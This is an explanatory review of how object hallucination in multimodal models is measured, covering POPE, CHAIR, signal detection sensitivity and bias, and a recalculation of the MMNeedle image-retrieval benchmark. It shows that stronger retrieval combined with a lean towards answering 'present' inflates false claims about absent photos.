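# Visual retrieval accuracy and false object claims in multimodal models

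## Finding what is there and noticing what is not: the terms and measures

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, usually with text, as input and outputs text, coordinates or a mask (a marked-out set of pixels). One common use is visual retrieval, which means finding the image, or part of an image, that fits a description. Grounding means tying words to a place in an image, usually with a box, a point or a mask.

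*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) describes the two most popular ways of training a model to ground objects in an image. With referring expressions, the model receives a description such as "the dog beside the boat" and returns a box around that dog, or receives the box and returns a description. With grounded captioning, the model describes the whole image and inserts a box for each object it mentions. The boxes are usually written as plain text, with four numbers giving the positions of the edges as fractions of the image's width and height.

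Suppose someone gives a model a photo of a beach and asks it to find the red umbrella. The photo shows a dog, some towels and a boat, but no umbrella, so the model should say there isn't one. If it replies that the umbrella is behind the boat, or draws a box around a patch of sand, it has made a false object claim, which is a statement, box, point or mask that presents an absent object as present. Researchers call this object hallucination.

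### "Where is it?" and "is it there?"

*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) separates questions about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a red umbrella?", from questions that assume it is, such as "Where is the red umbrella?" It does so because, when the object is absent, the second kind requires the model to notice a false premise that nobody asked it to check.

Most tests of grounding have used the "where" form, which researchers call referring expression comprehension. *VIRO* (2026) notes that the conventional version of this task assumes the object is always in the picture. That assumption fails for a visual search system, or for a robot looking for something in a building, because most of the images they process do not contain the target. *GREC* (2023) reported that existing collections of referring expressions contained no descriptions without a matching object,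 and introduced a benchmark that includes them.

Scoring on these tests compares the model's box with the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover between them:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) uses the usual rule that a predicted box is correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. (Other tests use "at least 0.5", which is the same in practice.) If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 30 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 7,000 square pixels and the union is 13,000. IoU is 0.54, so the box is correct. If the predicted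 box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 5,000 and the union is 15,000. IoU drops to 0.33, and the box is wrong even though it contains half of the true one.

An absent-target trial, or negative sample, is a test item in which the requested object is not in the image. There is no true box to compare with, so any box the model gives is wrong. The only correct response is to say that the object is absent, which is called rejection.

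When every trial in a test contains the target, a model gains by always giving a location, even when it is unsure. If its best box has a one in five chance of being right, giving that box earns 0.2 points on average. Answering that the target is absent earns zero, because that answer is always wrong on such a test. A high score on present targets therefore does not measure how well the model can judge that a target is absent.

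### Hits, false alarms and the leaning towards yes

Testing for presence requires both sorts of trial, and four things can happen:

| | Model answers "present" | Model answers "absent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target present | hit | miss |
| Target absent | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of target-present trials in which the model's output is "present". The false-alarm rate F is the share of target-absent trials with that same output. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine all four rates in the table.

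Accuracy alone does not show how well a model tells two cases apart, because it also depends on how readily the model says yes. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of wildlife photographs and asked whether both showed the same individual animal. They note that with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

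Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human observers, pulls these apart. It assumes that each trial yields some amount of evidence for the target. Trials with the target yield more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the observer answers "present" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates, which treat both distributions as bell curves of equal width:

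$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The same difference in rate changes z more when the rates are close to 0 or 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 raises z by 0.25, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 raises it by 1.10. Because z is infinite at exactly 0 or 1, Rayeed and colleagues first apply the log-linear correction, which adds one half to the count of each of the four outcomes.

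A d′ of 0 means that the model answers yes equally often whether or not the target is there. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering yes, and a positive c means it is biased towards answering no.

In an invented example, three models called Cautious, Eager and Sharp each process 200 beach photos, 100 of which contain a red umbrella.

| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
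| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Eager | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Sharp | 0.98 | 0.30 | 84% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

Cautious and Eager are equally good at telling the photos apart and differ only in how much evidence they need. Dong and colleagues report a similar pair of real language models, which had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on judging damaged buildings from photographs, warns that if yes is the right answer in most of a benchmark's cases, saying yes more readily can raise accuracy while the ability to discriminate stays the same or gets worse. A grounding test with only present targets is the extreme case, because yes is always right.

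Sharp has much higher sensitivity than Cautious, but it also reports an umbrella in 30 of the photos that have none, compared with 10 for Cautious. Both can be true because the false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold. If Sharp's threshold were raised until its false-alarm rate was also 0.10, it would still find about 90 of the 100 umbrellas, while Cautious finds 70. But a user who cannot change the threshold still gets the extra false alarms, which matter more when the target is rarer. In a library of 1,000 photos, ten of them with a red umbrella, Cautious would return about 7 correct photos and 99 false ones. Sharp would return about 10 correct photos and 297 false ones.

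### POPE: yes/no questions about objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the standard yes/no test of false object claims. Each item is a question of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version uses 500 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each picture has six questions, and the correct answer to three of them is yes.

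The absent objects are chosen differently in each of three versions. In the random version, they can be any kind of object not in the picture. The popular version uses the absent kinds that appear most often in the whole collection. The adversarial version uses the absent kinds that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, so a picture of a desk with a laptop and a mouse but no keyboard might be paired with a question about a keyboard.

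The choice of absent objects greatly affects the false-alarm rate. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, had a hit rate of 93 to 94% in all three versions of the test. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published accuracies, was 16% for random objects, 31% for popular ones and 45% for adversarial ones. Comparing false-alarm rates from tests that use different sets of absent objects is therefore risky.

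A weaker model from the same experiment, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. Half the correct answers were yes, so its accuracy was 50%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is POPE's main measure, was 66.67, even though its answers would have been the same without a picture. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of ways to correct such errors, therefore wants the share of yes answers reported with any POPE result.

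POPE is also becoming outdated, partly because some of its labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled (a scooter counted as a "motorcycle", for instance) and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7% were mislabelled and 4.3% were ambiguous. Many recent models already scored above 90% on both present and absent objects. *DASH* (2025) also judges the benchmark saturated, because so many of the remaining false positives are labelling errors.

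Correcting the labels can reverse which of two models appears more sensitive. Neuhaus and Hein's tables include the open models InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and PaliGemma2-3B. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL's false-alarm rate is about 21% and PaliGemma's is about 3% with either set of labels. The d′ values calculated from the original counts are 2.56 for InternVL and 2.76 for PaliGemma, so InternVL has more false alarms and lower sensitivity. With the corrected labels, the values are 3.66 and 3.19, so InternVL has higher sensitivity despite having about seven times the false-alarm rate. The size of that sensitivity gap is uncertain because InternVL's hit rate is so close to 1 that its d′ depends on about three missed objects out of 1,180. Still, these results suggest that a pair of models like Sharp and Cautious is plausible.

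### CHAIR and coverage: objects in free descriptions

In a yes/no question the tester picks the object. When a model describes a picture freely, it picks the objects itself, and the usual measure of its false claims is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

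$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one example, a captioning system described a woman on a bench talking on a cell phone, but there was no bench in the picture. The caption mentions three objects and one is absent, so CHAIR per object is 1/3 and the caption counts as containing an invented object. A program counts the objects by matching the caption's words to the 80 MSCOCO object categories with a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person"), then comparing the result with the picture's object labels and with captions that people wrote for it.

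CHAIR's weakness is that it depends on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues changed their request from "a short caption" to "a brief description", captions from one model, LLaVA, grew by about two fifths, and the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Conversely, if an image shows a woman, the one-word caption "woman" gets a perfect CHAIR score of zero but is nearly useless.

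Coverage makes up for this. It is the share of the objects really in an image that a caption mentions:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\text{present objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects present}}$$

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports coverage alongside CHAIR for nine models of that year. MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0% of the objects, and 13.6% of those it mentioned were absent. Qwen-VL covered only 49.4%, with 5.5% absent. GPT-4V had the highest coverage of all (67.1%) and the lowest CHAIR per object (4.6%), so a model can mention more objects without inventing a larger share of them. Even so, 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained at least one invented object, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's, probably because a fuller description has more chances for error. Which of the two makes more false claims therefore depends on whether one counts by object or by description.

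Coverage is similar to the hit rate. CHAIR resembles a false-alarm rate, but it divides by the number of objects the model mentioned, whereas F divides by the number of absent-target trials, so d′ cannot be computed from coverage and CHAIR. Both POPE and CHAIR also measure only kinds of object and, as Huang points out, do not cover every attribute or relation. If the beach photo had contained a blue umbrella and the model had described it as red, neither measure would have counted an error.

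How to weigh coverage against correctness depends partly on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people using automatic captions, in which some participants preferred coverage and others preferred correctness.

### The question

A model's ability to find what is there and its ability to notice what is not might improve together, improve independently, or trade off. It would be natural for them to improve together, since a model that recognizes objects more accurately should also be better at detecting that one is missing. Geigle and colleagues describe a similar intuition about training, that learning to link words to image regions should make a model less likely to mention objects it cannot locate. The two abilities might also improve independently, since a model can get very good at locating objects on tests that never include an absent one. Or they might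 trade off, if a model that gets better at finding objects also becomes more likely to say that absent ones are present. The results of *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (2024), which tests the search for one picture among up to 640, raised this last possibility.

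## Searching for one picture among up to 640: the MMNeedle test

Researchers often test how much text a language model can handle at once by hiding one fact (the needle) in a very long document (the haystack) and asking the model about it. *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, a June 2024 paper from a group at Rutgers University and Microsoft Research, introduced a version of this test built from photographs, called MMNeedle. The paper appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The group mainly wanted to measure how well models cope with many pictures, but they also left the needle out of half the trials. In the larger haystacks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at finding pictures, was among the worst at noticing that the needle was missing.

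### How the test works

The photos come from MSCOCO, the same collection that POPE uses. The researchers resized each one to 256 by 256 pixels and joined the photos into square grids with N rows and N columns, where N is 1, 2, 4 or 8. A model receives M of these grids, each as a separate image. M is either 1 or 10, because GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4V accepted at most ten images per request. The number of photos to search is

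$$M \times N^2$$

so a single grid holds 4, 16 or 64 photos, and ten grids hold 10, 40, 160 or 640. (The researchers skipped the case of one grid with one photo, since there is nothing to search.)

The model also receives a caption. In an example from *BERAG* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, the caption describes a blue airliner parked near an airport terminal. The matching photo is in the first grid, third row, second column, so the correct answer is "1, 3, 2".

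For trials with the target present, the researchers picked a random photo from the haystack and used one of its MSCOCO captions. For trials with the target absent, they used a caption from a photo outside the haystack. They built 5,000 trials of each kind per setting but scored only the first 1,000 of each, because querying commercial models was slow and expensive.

The instruction asks the model to "identify the sub-image that best matches the provided caption" and to reply with only the image number, row and column. It ends with "If no match is found, respond only with '-1'." The model is thus asked for a location first and told only at the end that there may be no match. The words "best matches" might also encourage it to give the closest photo even when none fits well. Putting the caption before the instruction instead of after it made no significant difference to GPT-4V, but the researchers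 tested this on only 100 trials, all with the target present. It is therefore unknown how much the false claims depend on the wording.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. The sampling procedure excludes the caption's original photo from the haystack, but it doesn't check whether another photo fits the caption just as well. MSCOCO contains many similar photos, such as those of surfers, pizzas and parked buses. The researchers drew on about 40,000 photos, so a haystack of 640 is 1.6% of the collection. A caption loose enough to fit 60 of the 40,000 would fit about one photo in an average haystack of 640, but it would fit a photo in only about 1.5% of haystacks of ten. Some claims counted as false in the largest haystacks may therefore be correct. This can't explain why a model almost never rejects anything, unless nearly every caption has a second match.

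### Three scores, and what counts as a claim

Exact accuracy is the share of trials where the photo is present in which the model gives the right grid, row and column. Random guessing would score 10% with 10 photos, 2.5% with 40, 0.6% with 160 and 0.16% with 640. Index accuracy requires only the right grid. Existence accuracy measures only whether the model correctly says if the photo is there.

The scoring program decides this last question by checking only whether the output is "-1". Any other output counts as correct on present trials and wrong on absent ones. If every output except "-1" is taken to mean "present", existence accuracy is the hit rate on present trials and the correct-rejection rate on absent ones. A model that always outputs gibberish would therefore have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

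IDEFICS2-8B, an open model, tended to begin its replies with "Answer:". With 16 photos in one grid, the scoring program credited it with rejecting only 20.2% of the absent captions. After the researchers stripped the prefix, the figure rose to 55.7%, although the model's answers had not changed. They describe this correction only for that setting.

Fuyu-8B, another open model, is a more extreme case. When there is only one grid, the grid number is always 1, yet Fuyu gave that number in at most 0.5% of present trials. It never output "-1", so its existence accuracy was still 100% on those trials but 0% on absent trials. By the test's rule, Fuyu made a false object claim in every absent trial, but it probably made few claims in the ordinary sense, since it could hardly follow the instruction.

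Commercial models have a smaller version of this problem because their built-in filters refuse some requests. The researchers excluded the refused trials, which were only dozens of the 2,000 in each setting.

### The five commercial models

The commercial models were Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 from Google, and GPT-4V and GPT-4o from OpenAI. The table shows the results with ten grids, in percent. "Found" is the exact accuracy when the target picture was present, and "rejected" is the correct-rejection rate when it was absent.

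| Model | 10 photos: found | rejected | 40 photos: found | rejected | 160 photos: found | rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.9 | 81.8 | 4.6 | 54.1 | 0.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 16.3 | 90.6 | 4.8 | 67.1 | 0.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 89.9 | 92.2 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4V | 72.4 | 90.6 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 34.8 | 26.9 | 1.3 |

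With ten photos, there is no sign of a trade-off between finding pictures and rejecting absent ones. GPT-4o found nearly every picture and rejected 89% of the absent ones, while Claude 3 Opus did worse on both. There is also no sign of one with four photos in a single grid, where GPT-4o had the highest exact accuracy of the five models (94.6%) and the second-highest rejection rate (91.9%).

The pattern appears in the larger haystacks. With 40 photos, GPT-4o found far more than any other model and had the lowest rejection rate. With 160, the two models that rejected the most, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus, found almost nothing. There are exceptions, such as Gemini Pro 1.5, which did better than GPT-4V on both measures with 40 photos. The tradeoff was also much smaller with 16 photos in one grid. GPT-4o found 83.0% and rejected 61.6%, while Claude 3 Opus found 12.3% and rejected 67.0%.

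The association also holds only between models. In GPT-4o's row, retrieval and rejection both fall as the haystack grows, and the other four rows show the same pattern. A larger haystack makes the target harder to find and contains more photos that a model could mistake for it.

With 640 photos, GPT-4o's exact accuracy was 1.0%, and the other four models scored between 0 and 0.6%, but their rejection rates ranged from 0.1% for GPT-4V and 0.2% for GPT-4o to 87.1% for Gemini Pro 1.0. Low resolution may partly explain the poor accuracy. Each of these grids is 2,048 pixels wide, but Claude 3 accepted at most 1,092 pixels and shrank anything larger, which would leave each photo about 136 pixels wide. In the researchers' preliminary studies, people could not reliably recognize these photos below 256 pixels.

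### The claim that better retrieval brings more hallucination

The researchers concluded that even the best commercial models hallucinate severely, and that commercial models with stronger retrieval, such as GPT-4o, "tend to suffer more from hallucination".

Five models are weak evidence for a tendency, especially since two come from OpenAI and two from Google. Comparing models from the same company removes some of the other differences between them, and the two pairs show different patterns. Between GPT-4V and GPT-4o, exact accuracy with 40 photos rose from 34.2% to 81.8%, while the rejection rate went from 36.0% to 34.8%. With 1,000 trials, each of those rejection rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so retrieval improved greatly with no measurable change in false claims. Between Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, exact accuracy rose from 4.8% to 45.2% and the rejection rate fell from 67.1%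 to 54.6%. The Gemini pair fits the claim even better with 160 photos, where the rejection rate fell from 56.0% to 18.8%, though exact accuracy rose only from 0.4% to 6.1%.

So only one of the two pairs supports the claim. The rest of the association comes from comparing different companies' models, which differ in many ways besides how well they find pictures.

The paper's own appendix contains further evidence against a general tendency. The researchers also ran trials with two or five captions at once, in which a model had to give a location or "-1" for each. When every caption was absent, a model got credit only if it rejected all of them. GPT-4o now did better than Claude 3 Opus on absent trials as well as on present ones:

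| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two captions, 10 photos: found both | 46% | 88% |
| Two captions, 10 photos: rejected both | 45% | 80% |
| Two captions, 40 photos: found both | 0% | 53% |
| Two captions, 40 photos: rejected both | 0% | 25% |
| Five captions, 10 photos: found all | 32% | 69% |
| Five captions, 10 photos: rejected all | 14% | 58% |

These figures rest on 100 present and 100 absent trials per setting, but the gaps are too large to be chance. With 160 photos and two captions, both models rejected almost nothing. With 40 photos and one caption, Claude rejected 54% of the absent captions and GPT-4o rejected 35%. If GPT-4o's false claims resulted directly from its better retrieval, adding a second caption should not have reversed this ranking. Instead, each model's use of the "-1" answer seems to depend on the form of the request.

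### The open models

The researchers also tested eight open models, which anyone can download. Only four accept several images at once, and those four found almost nothing with ten grids. Their best exact accuracy was 0.4%, in the easiest setting of ten separate photos. Two of the four, Fuyu-8B and LLaVA-Llama-3, never rejected a caption whose picture was absent in any of these settings.

With one grid, some open models had a little success. LLaVA-Llama-3 found 43.8% of the targets among four photos, not far behind Claude's 52.3%, but rejected only 11.1% of the absent captions, against Claude's 77.9%. The two versions of InstructBLIP rejected none. CogVLM2-Llama-3 and IDEFICS2-8B rejected about 90% of the absent captions but found only 7.3% and 18.9% of the present ones, respectively, less than the 25% a model would get by always guessing a location.

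Open models with weak retrieval varied widely in their rate of false claims, from rejecting none of the searches for an absent picture to rejecting nearly all of them. The MMNeedle paper limits its claim to the commercial models, and these results justify that limit.

A high rejection rate can mislead, because a model can get one by answering "-1" to most prompts. With ten separate photos, the open model mPLUG-Owl-v2 rejected 91.7% of the captions whose photo was absent, more than any commercial model except Gemini Pro 1.5. But it also answered "-1" in 84.1% of the trials in which the photo was present.

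### Later uses of the test

All five commercial models date from the first half of 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the absent-target trials on models from 2025 or 2026, so whether the pattern persists in current models is an open question. Two later papers use MMNeedle, but neither reports what happens when the photo is missing.

*Differential Multimodal Transformers* (2025) tests a change to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines how much each piece of the input influences the others. The change is meant to reduce noise and hallucination. The evaluation uses 200 samples, each with four photos in a grid, and asks whether the target is in the top or bottom half, then whether it is on the left or right. Neither question lets the model answer that the target is missing, so the experiment can't show whether the change reduces false claims about missing photos.

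*BERAG* improves retrieval further by giving each grid to a separate copy of the computation and weighting the copies by how likely each grid is to contain what the caption describes. The researchers applied this method to LLaVA-Llama-3, which had found none of the targets among ten photos in the original study. After training, it found 97.1% of them, about the same as GPT-4o. With 160 photos, it found 41.4%, compared with GPT-4o's 26.9%. Cutting each of the largest grids into four smaller ones brought its score with 640 photos to 42.5%, where every 2024 model had scored close to zero.

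The comparison somewhat favors the new system, which trained on captioned photos from another part of MSCOCO, but the gain is still large. The model was still instructed to output "-1" for a missing photo, but the paper reports only exact accuracy for this test. The system with the best published score at 160 photos therefore has no reported false-alarm rate. That rate would have been useful for comparison with the system's predecessor, which had a false-alarm rate of 100% on the same task.

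### How other search tests treat absence

Most other needle tests with pictures have no cases where the needle is missing. The test with the most similar name, MM-NIAH, comes from a different group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*. They pasted a cartoon into one of the pictures in a long illustrated document, then showed the model four cartoons and asked which one appears in the document. One of the four always does, so a model can succeed by picking the closest match.

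MM-NIAH also has a counting task that comes closer to testing absence. The model must list how many cartoons each picture in the document contains. A document can have up to 36 pictures, and at most five contain cartoons, so the right number for the others is presumably zero. But the score is the average share of list entries that are correct, so it doesn't separate invented cartoons from missed ones. The models also made a more basic error, often giving lists with the wrong number of entries.

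*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) also tests absence, but of an object within the target picture. Its questions take the form "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?", and the haystack contains up to 10,000 pictures. There is always a picture with a truck, but it may or may not contain a dog, and the two answers are balanced so that guessing scores 50%. A model may wrongly answer "yes" because it found the truck but falsely detected a dog beside it, or because it used the wrong picture, since some of the others do contain dogs.

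For comparison, Wu and colleagues also built a simple system around an object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and gives each a confidence score. The system picks the picture with the highest confidence for "truck" and then checks it for a dog. This design is reasonable if there is always a truck, but without one the system would still pick a picture and check it for a dog. For questions about several pictures at once, they instead used a confidence threshold, which, unlike a ranking alone, allows the answer that no picture qualifies.

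*MMLongBench* (2025) tested newer models on Visual Haystacks and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85.4% of questions about a single picture correctly. This accuracy doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which would be zero if all of Gemini's errors were wrong "no" answers and about 29% if they were all wrong "yes" answers. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a newer benchmark for search in crowded scenes, similarly argues that high accuracy on tests that check only the final answer may not show whether the model based its answer on the right part of the image.

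Video tests can have the same limitation. Willison (2025) quotes one from the technical report on Qwen3-VL, whose developers inserted a conspicuous frame into a long video and asked the model to find it and answer a question about it. Accuracy was 100% for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% for videos of about two hours. The model searched very well, but every video contained the frame. *Document Haystack* likewise hides pieces of text, some with a picture, in documents of 5 to 200 pages for the model to retrieve, and asks 8,250 questions in all.

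Two experiments do test whether a model can tell that the right item is missing from a set. One is in *BERAG*, on a different task, where the model answers questions about a photo using Wikipedia passages. A search program supplies the passages and sometimes misses the right one. For one version of the system, the researchers replaced the right passage with an empty one in half of the training examples, so that the model learned to choose the empty passage when nothing else fitted. They then tested 256 questions with five passages each, and the right passage was missing for about half of the questions. This version judged correctly whether the right passage was there 83.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the version without this training. The result suggests that a model can learn to detect failed searches if its training includes some, though the test used passages rather than photos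 and the two versions also used different decision rules.

The other experiment is *MIHBench* (2025), which asks yes/no questions about whether objects exist across several images. The published accuracies and shares of yes answers imply that half the questions concern absent objects, which makes it possible to calculate the false-alarm rates:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
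| Mantis | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52% | 8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 57% | 9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 63% | 11% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so those that noticed more of the present objects also reported more absent ones, much as in the larger MMNeedle haystacks. Four models are again too few to show that this holds generally. All four missed present objects far more often than they invented absent ones, whereas GPT-4o gave an answer other than "-1" almost 99% of the time when it searched 160 MMNeedle photos for one that was not there.

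## What the MMNeedle numbers show when they are recalculated

The claim that models with stronger retrieval also hallucinate more is based on exact accuracy and rejection rates. *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* also gives each model's hit rate, which makes it possible to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The paper does not calculate either, so all the d′ and c values, correlations and predicted rates below are new calculations from its published percentages.

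### Sensitivity and criterion with 40 photos

With 40 photos, GPT-4o had a hit rate of 0.996 and a false-alarm rate of 0.652. Since z(0.996) is 2.65 and z(0.652) is 0.39, its d′ is 2.65 − 0.39 = 2.26, and its c is −½ (2.65 + 0.39) = −1.52. The same steps give the values for the other commercial models:

| Model | Found | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
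| Claude 3 Opus | 4.6% | 66.6% | 45.9% | 0.53 | −0.16 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4.8% | 81.6% | 32.9% | 1.35 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4V | 34.2% | 98.3% | 64.0% | 1.77 | −1.24 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 45.2% | 98.8% | 45.4% | 2.39 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 99.6% | 65.2% | 2.26 | −1.52 |

GPT-4o separates present from absent photos much better than Claude 3 Opus does. Rayeed and colleagues call a d′ of 0.5, the measure of this separation, weak and a d′ of 2.0 strong. GPT-4o nevertheless makes more false claims, because it answers "present" on much less evidence. If its threshold were raised until its false-alarm rate fell to Claude's 45.9%, the bell-curve model predicts that it would still answer "present" in about 98% of the trials where the photo was there, compared with Claude's 67%.

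The tendency to answer yes also lowers GPT-4o's accuracy. Its answers about presence were right in 67% of trials, averaged over the two kinds of trial. With the same d′ and a threshold midway between the two distributions, it would have been right in about 87%. Claude was right in 60%, and moving its threshold to the midpoint would change almost nothing.

GPT-4o's hit rate depends on about four misses in 1,000 trials, so its d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.17. Its small deficit against Gemini Pro 1.5 could therefore easily be chance, but its lead over Claude is far too large to be.

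A model's criterion can also vary with the prompt and the benchmark. *Represented but misread* (2026), a paper on how language models judge texts, describes the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together, so a different wording of MMNeedle's prompt might give GPT-4o a different c. Dong and colleagues add that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. GPT-4o's −1.52 can therefore be compared with Claude's −0.16 on the same trials, but not with a value from POPE.

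Claude answered "present" in 66.6% of the trials that included the photo but gave the right position in only 4.6%. It named the right grid in 9.9%, not much more than the 6.7% expected if it had picked a grid at random each time it answered "present". Yet it answered "present" 21 points more often when the photo was there than when it was missing. So Claude apparently had some evidence that the photo was present but could not report where it was. Exact accuracy, the paper's measure of retrieval, therefore depends on keeping track of grids, rows and columns as well as on recognizing the picture.

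### When a model gives nearly the same answer every time

With 640 photos, Gemini Pro 1.0 rejected 87.1% of the captions whose photo was absent but, like mPLUG-Owl-v2 with ten photos, it also answered "-1" in most of the trials where the photo was present (81.9%). Its d′ is 0.22 and its c is +1.02, so its high rejection score comes mostly from a bias toward answering "-1".

With 640 photos, Claude 3 Opus rejected only 53.4% of the absent captions, but its d′ was 0.19, practically the same as Gemini's. Neither model found a single target at this size. The paper cites both models' results on absent captions as a sign of robustness to longer inputs, but the hit rates don't support that reading.

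GPT-4o has the opposite problem with 160 photos, answering "present" in every trial with the photo there and in 98.7% of the trials without it. With the log-linear correction, its d′ is 1.08 and its c is −2.75. That d′ would normally count as moderate, but it depends almost entirely on GPT-4o never having answered "-1" (absent) when the photo was there. Three such misses in 1,000 trials would have cut it to about 0.5.

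*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment that tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. All the models had hit rates of 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only their false alarms, and neither d′ nor c could separate sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity and bias also can't be separated in the MMNeedle results for GPT-4o with 160 photos.

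GPT-4o's answers about whether the target was present had become nearly useless. They were right in 50.7% of trials, when a model that always answers "present" gets 50%. Yet GPT-4o located 26.9% of the targets, while guessing would have located 0.6%, so it had good evidence of the target's presence in roughly a quarter of the trials that contained one. If it could tell those recognitions from its guesses, it could have answered "present" only when it recognized the photo and been right in about 63% of trials. It seems to have stopped using the "-1" answer while it could still recognize some of the photos.

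With 640 photos, GPT-4o's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 99.8%, so d′ is exactly zero. It located only 1.0% of the targets at that size, so it had little retrieval ability that a d′ of zero could hide.

### How little five models can show

A rank correlation puts a number on the paper's claim. It compares two orderings of the same models, and is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Applied to exact accuracy and the false-alarm rate of the five commercial models, it gives:

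| Photos | 4 | 10 | 16 | 40 | 64 | 160 | 640 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation (calculated) | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

A positive value means that the models that found more photos also made more false claims.

Five models can be ranked in only 120 orders. If retrieval and false claims were unrelated and every order were equally likely, 27 of the 120 orders would give a correlation of 0.5 or more. Six of the 120, or 5%, would give a correlation at least as high as the 0.87 found with 160 photos. Counting equally strong correlations in the other direction doubles that to 10%. The 0.87 is also the largest of seven values, so singling it out overstates the evidence further.

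The ranks also depend on differences too small to measure reliably. With 40 photos, the false-alarm rates of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 are 45.9% and 45.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Swapping those two would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, while swapping GPT-4V and GPT-4o instead would lower it to 0.3. With 160 photos, the two lowest exact accuracies are both 0.4%.

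The calculation also treats models from the same company as independent. With 160 photos, much of the correlation comes from OpenAI's two models, which have both the highest exact accuracies and the highest false-alarm rates. A shared feature of their training could produce both results.

The results from the same five models support a more favorable claim equally well. With 40 photos, exact accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with both sensitivity (d′) and the leaning towards yes. The models that found more photos were better at separating present from absent ones and also more inclined to answer "present". The false-alarm rate rises with the leaning towards yes and falls with sensitivity, and in this test the leaning had the larger effect.

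### More photos, more chances of a false match

The growth of false claims within each model may simply reflect the number of photos that it could mistake for the target.

Suppose each wrong photo has the same chance p of looking enough like the caption to pass as a match, and that these chances are independent. The probability that none of n photos passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate is

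$$F = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

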